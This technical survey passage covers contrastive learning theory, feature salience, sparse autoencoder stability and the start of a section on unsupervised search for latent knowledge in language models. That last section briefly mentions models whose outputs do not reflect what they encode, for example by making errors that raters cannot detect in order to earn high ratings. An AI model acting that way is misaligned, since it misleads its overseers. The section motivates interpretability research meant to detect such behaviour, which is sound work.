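The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten seeds. A perfect and a useless representation can have equal loss. For example, the perfect one could consist of the first ten numbers, and the useless one of the signs of numbers 11 to 20. Shrinking a number does not change its sign, so both representations are the same for every copy of an input, and both spread the inputs out equally well. But the signs contain no information about the label.

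Of the encoders that Saunshi and colleagues trained, the linear map had the worst loss but by far the best accuracy. A linear map cannot compute a sign, so its output changes with the shrinking factor t whenever a shrunken coordinate contributes to it. Since t has mean ½ and t² has mean ⅓, the correlation between two copies of a shrunken coordinate is (½)²/⅓ = ¾, compared with 1 for an untouched coordinate. A linear map therefore lowers its loss by favouring the first ten coordinates, which are not shrunk. Using a close relative of the SimCLR loss, Saunshi and colleagues proved that when a label depends on just one of these ten, a linear encoder's error rate is at most 320 times the gap between its loss and the best loss any linear encoder can reach.

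The example suits linear encoders by design. The label is a linear function of the input, so a linear classifier on the raw inputs would also have been perfect. The example shows that restricting the encoder can make contrastive learning work where it would otherwise fail, but not that linear encoders are a good choice in general.

Training the two-layer networks with weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, raised accuracy by about 15 points and left the loss almost unchanged. Watching the loss could not have revealed this improvement. Saunshi and colleagues chose the strength of the weight decay from seven values by comparing accuracy on the label.

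### Shuffling the identities of the examples

Saunshi and colleagues proved that a useless representation like the one for the cube exists whenever augmentations are disjoint, meaning that no altered copy could have come from two different inputs. Their three-step proof assumes that all N inputs are equally likely and that each of the two labels applies to half of them.

1. Replace the vectors of all copies of an input by their average. This never raises the loss, so it is enough to consider encoders that give each input a single vector. Disjointness is essential here, because a copy that belonged to two inputs would need two vectors.
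2. Shuffle the vectors among the inputs, so that a dog may receive the vector that belonged to a truck. The loss compares every input with every other input on equal terms, so it depends only on the collection of vectors and not on which input has which. It stays exactly the same.
3. Count. Shuffling can pair the vectors with the labels in an enormous number of ways, and a linear classifier can reproduce only a few of them.

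A small case illustrates the third step. Twenty inputs can be divided into two labelled groups of ten in 184,756 ways. If each input has a vector of two numbers, a standard bound limits linear classifiers through the origin to 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 different labellings. Allowing up to two mistakes multiplies this limit by 211, to 44,521, which is still too few to cover all the divisions. So for some shuffle, every such classifier gets at least three of the twenty inputs wrong. The guaranteed error rate approaches one half as the number of inputs grows relative to the length of the vectors. On the 50-dimensional cube, with vectors of 20 numbers, it is within a millionth of one half by the formula in the proof.

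Collecting more data does not help, because the shuffle leaves the loss over the entire distribution unchanged. The argument also applies to vectors normalized to a fixed length, as in SimCLR, provided that training draws the augmentations for every input from the same distribution.

The shuffled encoder has to distinguish each individual input and map it to an arbitrary vector. The theorem allows an encoder to compute any function, so a restricted encoder could still succeed. But the theorem rules out any guarantee based only on the augmentations and the value of the loss. Like the disentanglement theorem, it proves that bad solutions exist but doesn't show that training will reach them.

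### Photographs with a hidden code

Saunshi and colleagues trained three ordinary image architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. The Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer cut the image into patches and learn how to combine them. The team measured both the contrastive loss and the accuracy of a linear classifier on images outside the training set, so memorised training images could not explain the differences between architectures.

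With the full set of SimCLR augmentations (cropping, flipping, colour changes, conversion to greyscale and blurring), the three architectures behaved similarly. Removing random cropping, and then flipping as well, made the architectures behave differently, and networks with similar losses had different accuracies.

In a further test, the team deliberately made the augmentations disjoint. They computed a 128-bit hash of each photograph, an effectively unique code, and wrote it into 16 pixels of every altered copy. These "hash pixels" barely change how the picture looks, but they identify which copies come from the same photograph, so a network can do the contrastive task from those pixels alone.

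ViT and MLP-Mixer reached much lower losses than ResNet-18, but their accuracy fell almost to that of random guessing. ResNet-18 was unaffected and classified the photographs well, even though its loss remained far from the minimum. Choosing the network with the lowest contrastive loss would therefore have ruled out the only one that worked. Because the comparison is between whole architectures, it does not show which property of ResNet-18 made it ignore the code.

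A low contrastive loss is evidently compatible with a poor representation even under the full set of standard alterations. Saunshi and colleagues searched for a bad solution with these alterations to answer the objection that the hash is artificial and that similar behaviour under the full set shows architecture to be unimportant there. During training, they subtracted from each vector the average vector of its class before computing the loss, which removed any incentive to separate the classes. With this change and a small modification to ResNet, they found representations with low contrastive loss and poor accuracy. They needed the labels to do this, so ordinary training may never reach such representations.

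### Do augmentations of different images overlap?

Earlier theories of contrastive learning relied on overlap between crops of different images. If a tight crop of one dog could have come from a photograph of another dog, the loss pulls the representations of the two photographs together, and a chain of such overlaps can join all dogs into one group. HaoChen and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a guarantee whose strength depends on how densely the overlaps connect each class.

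Saunshi and colleagues tested the assumption that altered copies of different photographs often coincide. They trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 5,000 training photographs in a single CIFAR-10 class an altered copy came from. If copies of different photographs often coincided, no classifier could do this reliably. Averaged over the ten classes, the network was right on more than 99.5% of new altered copies. The same held after they removed alterations or added hash pixels.

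The earlier guarantee is nearly useless when the overlap is this small. With an identification error of 0.5%, the measure of connection is at most about 0.01 for representations that are short relative to the number of images. The guarantee divides any shortfall from the best possible loss by the square of a gap no larger than this, which multiplies the shortfall by a factor on the order of 10,000.

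The test makes overlap an unlikely explanation of success on CIFAR-10 itself, but it cannot measure overlap among all possible photographs. Five thousand photographs are a sparse sample of all possible dog photographs, and two photographs that share no copies in the sample could be linked through others missing from it.

### News articles

Saunshi and colleagues found the same pattern in text when they compared three encoders on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The simplest, a bag of words, averages one learned vector per word and so ignores word order. The other two, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) and a transformer, read the words in sequence and can compute far more functions.

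| Altered copies | Result for the two sequence models |
|---|---|
| Delete a random 30% of words | GRU does well, transformer fails |
| Delete 30% and shuffle the rest | Transformer improves, but stays behind the bag of words |
| Keep only the first or the second half | Both fail |
| Keep the first half, the second half or the whole text | Both do well |

The bag-of-words model identified the topic about 90% of the time in all four conditions, although its contrastive loss was somewhat worse than the other models'. When the transformer failed to identify the topic, it still gave nearly identical vectors to copies of the same article. But the vectors had the same distribution for all four topics, much as they would after a shuffle.

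Overlap does not easily explain the last row of the table. Adding the whole text as a possible copy makes it easier to tell which article a copy came from, so under the older theories it should have hurt performance. A mismatch between training on fragments and testing on whole articles was not the problem either, since averaging the representation over many altered copies gave nearly the same results. Vector length also mattered, though Saunshi and colleagues had no theory for why. With half-texts as copies, the GRU did poorly when its vectors had 128 numbers, but almost as well as the bag of words when they had only two.

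### Which groups an encoder can form

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, set out to explain why a limited encoder can succeed where an unlimited one may fail. They imagine a graph in which every possible altered copy is a point, and a line joins two points if they can be copies of the same input. If augmentations are disjoint, this graph falls into as many separate clusters as there are inputs. Only some ways of grouping these clusters are open to a given encoder, however. Their version of the loss is

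average of ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + λ · ‖average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ − I‖².

The first term measures disagreement between copies. The second is zero when each output has an average square of 1 and different outputs are uncorrelated, so minimizing it prevents the encoder from giving every input the same vector.

HaoChen and Ma illustrate the role of capacity with four clusters at the corners of a square, which could represent the four coloured shapes. If the augmentation changes neither colour nor shape, an unrestricted encoder can build its outputs from four independent patterns: a constant, colour, shape, and the product of colour and shape, which groups opposite corners together. Any two of these give a two-output encoder a loss of zero. If it uses colour and the product, no straight line in the representation separates circles from squares, even though the two outputs together determine the shape.

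A linear encoder without a constant term can produce only colour, shape and mixtures of the two, not their product. With two outputs, it can reach zero loss only by using both colour and shape, up to a rotation, and a linear classifier can then recover either one. With one output, it might encode colour, shape or any mixture, so the designer still has the original problem that the loss does not determine which.

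The general theory calls a set of clusters "minimal implementable" under two conditions. Some encoder in the allowed class must be able to give each cluster its own code, with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. And no allowed encoder may be able to split one of the clusters into well-separated parts. Let α be the probability that two copies of an input fall in different clusters. Let β be the smallest value, over all allowed encoders and all clusters, of the average squared difference between copies of one input divided by that between random members of the cluster. A high β means that every attempt to split a cluster also separates many copies that belong together. If the labels are constant on each cluster, a linear classifier on the best allowed representation has a mean squared error of at most

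(α/β) · P_max / (P_min − α),

where P_max and P_min are the shares of data in the largest and smallest clusters. With ten equal clusters, α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 0.01.

The theorem requires the encoder to have exactly as many outputs as there are implementable clusters. HaoChen and Ma explain that a limited encoder with more outputs may fill them with the wrong features and still omit the right ones. This may be one reason vector length can matter, as it did for the GRU, although the theorem does not cover that experiment.

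Restricting the encoder can greatly reduce the number of outputs it needs. On a cube with 50 coordinates, 10 of which the augmentation leaves unchanged, a linear encoder with 10 outputs that minimises the loss always supports a perfect classifier for any one of those 10. An unrestricted encoder can minimise the loss and still be useless for this label, even with 2⁴⁹ outputs (more than 500 trillion). For labels that depend on the 10 coordinates in more complicated ways, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outputs are enough for a one-layer network with a ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero.

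HaoChen and Ma also report a test on CIFAR-10 in which ResNet-18 could implement only a small number of clusters. This is compatible with the finding that the same architecture can tell 5,000 photographs apart. A classifier is correct as long as the right output is the largest, whereas implementing a cluster means producing values close to 1 inside it and 0 outside, which is much harder. The theory leaves out the course of training, since it assumes the learner finds the best encoder in its class. It cannot explain why weight decay improved the two-layer network on the cube.

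### When the best representation is a distorted one

The label in these examples depended only on what the augmentation preserved. A designer may instead want the encoder to recover all the hidden quantities behind the data, including those the augmentation changes. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) asked when contrastive learning achieves this. In their model, a hidden point z lies on a sphere, and an unknown process g turns it into an observation g(z). The encoder f maps the observation back to a point on a sphere. The encoder succeeds if the combined map h(z) = f(g(z)) is a rotation or reflection, which preserves all distances between hidden points.

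Their central requirement is the diversity condition. It holds if, for almost every hidden point z, every region of the sphere that has positive probability overall also has positive probability of containing z's partner in a pair of copies. An augmentation that changes colour but never shape violates the condition, because a circle can never have a square as its partner.

In the ideal case, hidden points are spread evenly over the sphere, and each point z has a partner z̃ with probability density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), which favours nearby points but excludes none. With unlimited negatives, the loss is lowest when the encoder's similarities reproduce this density. h(z)·h(z̃) must then equal z·z̃ for almost all pairs, and a map that preserves all these products is a rotation or reflection.

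Now split z into a part u that the augmentation never changes and a part v that it does. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that some distorted map then has a strictly lower loss than every rotation. Their construction shrinks v slightly and rescales the result to length 1:

h(u, v) = (u, cv) / ‖(u, cv)‖, with c a little below 1.

For example, let u = 0.6, v = (0.8, 0) and ṽ = (0, 0.8). The true similarity of the partners is 0.6² + 0 = 0.36, and every rotation preserves it. The distortion with c = 0.9 raises it to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.81 × 0.64) ≈ 0.41, which lowers the part of the loss due to partners. The distortion also makes the points slightly less evenly spread, which raises the part due to negatives. For a very small distortion, the decrease is proportional to 1 − c and the increase shrinks faster than that, so the total loss falls.

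On the 50-dimensional cube, the good and bad representations had the same loss. Here the intended representation has a higher loss than the alternative, as shape did when the colours moved apart to ±1.1, and a more flexible encoder does not change this.

### How badly recovery fails, and what restores it

The theorem involves only a slight distortion, but trained encoders produced much larger ones. Zaliaduonis and colleagues generated data from points on an ordinary sphere in five ways and measured recovery by R², the share of the variation in the hidden points that a linear function of the representation can predict. To violate the diversity condition, they kept the first of the three hidden coordinates the same within each pair. They compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a general-purpose network with little built-in structure, with "inverse encoders" designed to undo each generating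 process. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Process that generates the data | MLP, condition holds | MLP, condition fails | Inverse encoder, condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (no change) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Linear map to seven dimensions | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Patches (rotations that differ by slice) | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Spiral (a twist about one axis) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
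| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | none available |

The spiral may not be a real exception. Its five runs with the standard loss varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.33, and a separate set of runs with the same loss averaged only 0.33.

Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere accounts for a third of the variation, so an encoder that kept only the fixed coordinate in readable form would score 0.33. Values near 0.05 are far lower, so the MLP evidently scrambled even the coordinate that every pair shared. With 2,000 negatives (the size of a training batch) and the team's temperature of 0.3, an encoder that gave partners identical vectors and spread them evenly over the sphere would have a loss of about 5.70. The MLP's loss on the identity process ended at 5.71, so it had apparently discarded the two changing coordinates and wound the fixed one around the whole sphere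 like thread on a ball. The result resembles the shuffled representations of Saunshi and colleagues, in which the information is present but a linear classifier cannot extract it.

Fixing just one of ten hidden coordinates, a small violation, reduced R² from 0.97 to 0.02 when the process was linear. Fixing nine gave 0.30, far below the 0.9 those nine could have supplied.

The inverse encoders recovered the hidden points although their losses were higher, 6.06 against 5.71 on the identity process. They succeeded because they could not easily form the winding map, just as the linear encoder on the cube could not read signs. But their designers had to know the process in advance. The inverse encoder for the spiral estimates how far each point has turned and rotates it back, using the true number of turns. The one for patches contains the actual rotation angles. These results show that the right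 architecture can compensate for poor augmentations, but not how to find that architecture when the process is unknown.

Designers know only roughly how photographs are generated, for example that nearby pixels belong together. Zaliaduonis and colleagues compared ResNet-18, a ViT and an MLP of similar size on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 was the most accurate and the MLP the least under every set of augmentations, and removing cropping widened the gap between them. These results fit the theory and agree with the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, but they are indirect evidence. Nobody knows the true hidden coordinates of a photograph, and accuracy at naming its class does not measure whether an encoder has recovered them.

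### Correcting the loss

The distorted map achieves a lower loss because the negatives come from the whole sphere, while the partners come only from points with the same u. Zaliaduonis and colleagues therefore proposed a corrected loss whose negatives also share u with the original point. They proved that every rotation minimizes this loss if the temperature matches the spread of the partners.

Other maps also minimise the corrected loss. For example, rotating each circle of constant u by a different amount twists the sphere but preserves the distance between any two points on the same circle. The corrected loss never compares points on different circles, so it does not change. It no longer favours the wrong solution, but it does not favour the right one either, so the choice again depends on the encoder's inductive bias.

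With the corrected loss, the MLP's R² was between 0.60 and 0.65 on all five processes. This was a large improvement on four of them, but on the spiral the average fell from 0.72 to 0.62. All five scores were well below those of the inverse encoders trained with the ordinary loss. The corrected loss also made the inverse encoders worse, lowering their scores from 0.87–1.00 to 0.57–0.71. Mixing the two kinds of negatives sometimes worked better than using either alone. On patches, for example, the MLP reached 0.82 when 30% of its negatives shared u. However, the best proportion varied by process, and finding it required the true hidden points.

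Applying the correction exactly also requires knowing u, which is part of what the encoder is supposed to discover. One substitute is to use further altered copies of the same input as negatives, since they share whatever the augmentation preserves. This requires many extra copies of every input and loses some of the comparison between different inputs that contrastive learning normally relies on. Zaliaduonis and colleagues present the corrected loss mainly as a theoretical diagnostic, not as a practical replacement.

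## What makes a learner prefer one feature, and how to measure it

When a loss allows several solutions, which one a learner finds is rarely arbitrary. VAEs tend to follow the local directions of greatest variation, and two of the three image networks relied on a barely visible code. Researchers call a feature salient, or prominent, if it stands out in the data or activations so that a given method tends to find it first. This definition is circular unless they can measure salience before seeing which feature the method finds. They measure it by how much of the variance a feature accounts for, how easily a linear classifier can read it, how early in training it appears, and how complex a computation it requires. These four measures often agree, but not always.

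### A change of units

A finer unit for shape breaks the tie between the two groupings in favour of shape, just as a finer unit for colour broke it in favour of colour. If we record the shape of the four objects in units five times finer, circles are at +5 and squares at −5. Grouping by shape still has a total squared error of 4, but grouping by colour now has an error of 4 × 25 = 100.

With the new units, k-means also groups by shape from more starting points. Of the six pairs of the four objects it can start from, four now lead it to group by shape, compared with two before. The other two pairs, whose objects share a shape, still lead it to group by colour, where it gets stuck as it did in the earlier near-tie. A single run can therefore stop at 25 times the lowest loss, but a user who tries all six pairs and keeps the result with the lowest loss will always get shape.

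PCA depends on the units in the same way, because its first component is the direction of largest variance, as *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) explains. On the original square, a direction at angle θ to the colour axis has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so PCA may return any direction. On the stretched square, the variance is cos²θ + 25 sin²θ, so the first component is shape, with 25/26 (96%) of the total variance. Rebuilding the objects from shape alone leaves a squared error of 4, and from colour alone 100, the same as with k-means.

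Dividing by the standard deviation, which restored the tie earlier, is just another choice of units. The activations of a neural network have no natural units either. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's activation by five and dividing its outgoing weights by five makes its variance 25 times as large without changing the network's output.

### Why high-variance directions come first

PCA favours variance by definition. Gradient descent has no such rule, but it can have a similar effect in linear networks with several layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed why in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

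Consider a linear autoencoder with one hidden layer, and suppose that its starting weights keep the principal components separate. Each component then passes through one encoder weight a and one decoder weight b. A component with variance v contributes v(1 − ab)² to the average squared error, so the error disappears when ab = 1. If τ is the inverse of the learning rate, the equations of Saxe and colleagues become

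τ da/dt = v·b(1 − ab) and τ db/dt = v·a(1 − ab).

Each weight grows at a speed proportional to the other, so if both start near zero, almost nothing happens at first and then growth accelerates. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows τ du/dt = 2v·u(1 − u), and the time it takes to grow from u₀ to u₁ is

t = (τ/2v) · ln[ u₁(1 − u₀) / (u₀(1 − u₁)) ].

This time is inversely proportional to the variance. On the stretched square, with u₀ = 0.001, shape reaches half strength after 0.14τ and colour after 3.45τ. When shape has reached 99% of its final strength, colour is still below 0.2%. Stopping training at that point would leave a representation of almost only shape, although a network with two hidden units would eventually learn both.

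Saxe and colleagues derived their main result for networks that map inputs to separate outputs, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. In these networks, the speed of learning depends on how strongly an input pattern is related to an output pattern. They explain that if a network has too few hidden units to learn every pattern, the only stable end point keeps the strongest ones. So after a slight disturbance, a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit would eventually leave a colour solution on the stretched square, whereas k-means would stay there.

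They expected their analysis to carry over only partly to nonlinear networks, and the evidence since then is mixed. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) found that these networks also learn the components with the largest variance fastest. But *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on states of the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins used to study phase transitions, learned the top 13 principal components mostly at the same time. Some of those components have similar variances, which would make any order among them less distinct.

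### Where the measures disagree

To measure a feature's share of variance in a trained network, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, fitted a linear regression that predicts the activations φ(x) from the feature's value f(x). With the mean activation subtracted, the share is

R² = 1 − (average of ‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(x)‖²),

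where W holds the regression weights. A linear readout goes the other way and predicts the feature from the activations. The stretched square shows how different the answers can be. The last column of the table is for the feature that separates one pair of opposite corners (red circle and blue square) from the other.

| Measure | Shape | Colour | Opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 96% | 4% | 0% |
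| Accuracy of the best linear classifier | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Time to half strength in a linear autoencoder | 0.14τ | 3.45τ | no such component |
| Hidden layers needed to compute it | none | none | at least one |

Shape is far more salient than colour by share of variance and order of learning, but the two are equal by linear readout and complexity. The third feature accounts for none of the variance, although the two coordinates determine it completely. A claim that one feature is more salient than another is therefore incomplete without the measure, and the measure that matters is the one the learner's loss or training responds to. K-means and PCA respond to variance, while a method that looks for a confident linear classifier might not.

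### When two features fit equally well

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested what networks learn when two features are equally useful. They generated images of objects with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and made two of these features each predict the label perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. After training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these images, they used linear classifiers to decode each feature from the activations. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The less decodable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training.

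The untrained networks already showed the same order (colour, shape, texture). At least in these experiments, then, linear readout from an untrained network can predict which feature a trained network will prefer, and it takes little compute. The training was supervised, but the labels fitted both features equally well, so they left open the same kind of choice as an ambiguous unsupervised loss.

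A learner can prefer an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs. Half of each list carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which requires a nonlinear computation. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. Training used just 256 examples, so part of the effect may come from how much data the network needs to learn the hard feature.

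Lampinen and colleagues then gave each feature its own output, so the features no longer competed to predict one label. They trained a four-layer network to predict both an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network predicted both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature still dominated the activations of the last hidden layer. Keeping only the top two principal components of these activations fully preserved the easy feature but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance. Recovering the hard feature took at least four components. Adding more easy features pushed the hard one into still later components.

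The network still used the hard feature despite its small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer about either feature, without changing its answer about the other, by shifting the activations along that feature's direction. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift, as expected for a feature that occupies less variance.

They traced the imbalance to two main causes. First, networks learn the easy feature first, and training the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. Second, networks can represent a nonlinear feature in more ways than a linear one. For example, they can build "exactly one of X and Y is true" from "at least one is true" and "not both are true", or from "X but not Y" and "Y but not X". A regression on the final feature misses the variance in these intermediate steps. When they trained the hard feature first and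 also counted the variance from every pattern of its inputs, the imbalance disappeared. A feature present in 10% of examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

These tendencies have exceptions. When trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network slightly favoured the hard feature by the end. In images of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks gave colour the most variance, but ResNets gave it to shape, although they still learned colour first and shape last. So a network can give the most variance to the feature it learns last. When the images contained three objects and each property had only two classes, ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape.

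*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) returns to the network with one easy and one hard feature, reports their shares as over 50% and about 5%, and examines how such a gap affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same set of hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. A researcher judging by similarity alone would conclude that networks with the same function were doing different things.

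### Sparse autoencoders with new seeds

Many researchers look for features in language models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations h, computes a longer vector z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds h from it:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here σ is a nonlinear function that sets many entries of z to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², often with a penalty on the size of z. Each entry of z is a latent, and its column in W_dec is the direction it adds to the activations. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one understandable feature. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the squared error rewards reconstructing high-variance features, so this method may neglect a feature like the hard one above.

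Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random seed. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on activations from the language model Pythia 160M. Both saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, they paired the latents of the two autoencoders one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

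Only 42% of the latents were shared between training runs, and only 30% for a larger autoencoder with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run can miss features that a person would recognise. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

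The overlap also depended on the architecture. Paulo and Belrose used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest entries of z, and found that autoencoders with ReLU units and a penalty on z were more stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent had a close match in the other 95. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. At similar sparsity, the ReLU version had 81% stable and 0.3% unstable latents, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK.

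The unstable latents changed individually from run to run, but together they occupied much the same subspace each time, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs produce different axes within that subspace, an ambiguity much like that of rotations in the disentanglement problem. They showed with artificial data that this can happen, though not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model. Removing the unstable latents also damaged reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

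### The geometry built into an architecture

Repeating a run with new seeds cannot reveal features that the architecture makes hard to find in every run. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what different sparse autoencoders assume about how a model arranges concepts, by examining the region of activation space where a latent is active. For a ReLU latent, this region is the set of points where w·h + b > 0, which lies on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can therefore respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

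A TopK latent is active where its score is among the k largest, so its region depends on the other latents and can take more complicated shapes. TopK works best for concepts that lie at different angles from the origin. Since k latents are active for every input, it also assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues built data that break each assumption. In one two-dimensional dataset, no straight line could separate some clusters of points from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every point of a cluster and nowhere else. The best ReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if k was larger than its number of dimensions.

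Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, an autoencoder whose latents respond to distance from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test and adapted to the different dimensions in the second. These tests suited SpaDE because they built it to handle these two properties, and they acknowledge that it also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts. They compare their result to the earlier one on disentanglement because in both, the learner's bias has to match the structure of the data.

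*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a related distinction between methods that treat concepts as directions, as standard sparse autoencoders do, and methods that treat them as points. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it also argues that a concept with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of axes. If so, we should expect runs with different seeds to disagree somewhat even when they have all found the concept.

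### Six ways to test for a bias

One can train different learners on the same data with the same loss function, then compare representations that reach the same loss. The comparison with and without weight decay on the 50-dimensional cube was a test of this kind. If the representations differ, the value of the loss does not determine the representation. But if the learners differ in many ways, as a ResNet and a transformer do, the comparison does not show which of those ways is responsible.

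Repeating the training with new seeds measures how much the result depends on the random start. If a procedure reaches a rival solution one time in ten, there is a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance that ten runs all miss it, and it takes 29 runs to bring this below 5%. Adding more runs cannot reveal a bias that they all share.

Researchers can also plant a rival feature whose values they know and see whether the learner finds it instead of the target. The hash pixels were one such feature, and a random word added to a language model's prompts can be another. If the learner finds the rival, the method has no built-in protection against a rival of that strength, but the result gives little evidence about whether ordinary data contain one. Varying the rival's strength shows how salient a natural feature would have to be to cause the same failure. A control with an equally large but meaningless change,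 like the random noise that Zietlow and colleagues added to their images, helps rule out that any disturbance would cause the failure.

A score for a learned representation means little without a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score from an untrained network or a random direction, and it can be far above guessing. In Hermann and Lampinen's images of large letters made of small letters, a linear classifier on an untrained AlexNet identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. The ceiling is the score of a classifier trained with labels on the same activations. If the floor is 60%, the ceiling is 90% and an unsupervised method reaches 80%, the method has closed two thirds of the gap. A high ceiling with a score near the floor suggests that the information was present but the method found something else. The ceiling requires labels, so it can be computed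 only for questions that somebody can already answer. The classifier trained with labels may also have used a feature that merely correlates with the target in the labelled examples.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have different biases. K-means and PCA both return shape on the stretched square, but both minimise squared error, so the second result adds almost nothing to the first. Disagreement is often more informative, because at most one of two incompatible answers can be the target.

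The last method is to construct a bad solution and compute its loss. This can be done by hand, as on the cube, or by using labels to steer training away from the target, as Saunshi and colleagues did with photographs. If the bad solution has as low a loss as the good one, minimizing the loss does not rule it out, even if ordinary runs find the good one. The construction does not show that ordinary training would reach the bad solution, so it needs to be combined with repeated runs or a planted rival. Failing to find a bad solution is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search may have been poor.

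### Why stability does not identify the target

Suppose the designer of the stretched square wants the learner to find colour. Running k-means from all six starts and keeping the lowest-error solution returns shape on every fresh sample, and so does PCA. The result is perfectly stable but wrong. If the designer recorded colour in the finer units instead, both methods would return colour just as consistently. Stability depends on how clearly one solution beats the others, not on which one the designer wants.

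In practice, stability across runs may favour features that are easy to learn. Hermann and Lampinen compared the activations of networks trained several times on the same task, using a correlation that is 1 when two networks arrange all images in the same way. The correlation averaged 0.62 for networks trained to recognise shape and 0.41 for networks trained on the harder task of recognising texture. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62. A designer who wanted texture but kept whichever representation was most consistent across runs would tend to choose the wrong one.

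Runs can also agree because they share a setting that nobody meant to test, such as the random seed. Another team had found matching features in sparse autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that every autoencoder in that collection had started from the same seed, and they think the match probably depends on this.

A feature that is unstable across seeds can still be real. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the autoencoders recovered them in nearly every run. The other twenty all lay in one plane, and latents for these reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A researcher who kept only the features that recurred across seeds would have discarded most of those twenty, even though they were real by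 construction.

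## Searching for a language model's knowledge with a consistency loss

A language model's output does not always reflect the information inside the model. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model trained to earn high ratings may make errors that its raters cannot detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, expected such models to still encode whether a statement is true, because truth is useful for many tasks. They therefore searched the activations for latent knowledge, the information a model encodes and uses whether or not its output states it. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels, so, as with every other unsupervised loss, the question is whether the loss determines the target.

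### Why search without labels

A researcher who had the correct answers could train a probe on them. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they hoped to avoid using labels. Researchers can easily confuse what they know, what they think the model knows and what it actually knows, and their labels reflect only what they know themselves. If a model encodes both what is true and what people believe, labels on questions that people answer correctly fit both features equally well. Questions that nobody can answer have no labels. The team adds that in many ordinary cases labels are feasible and a good place to start.

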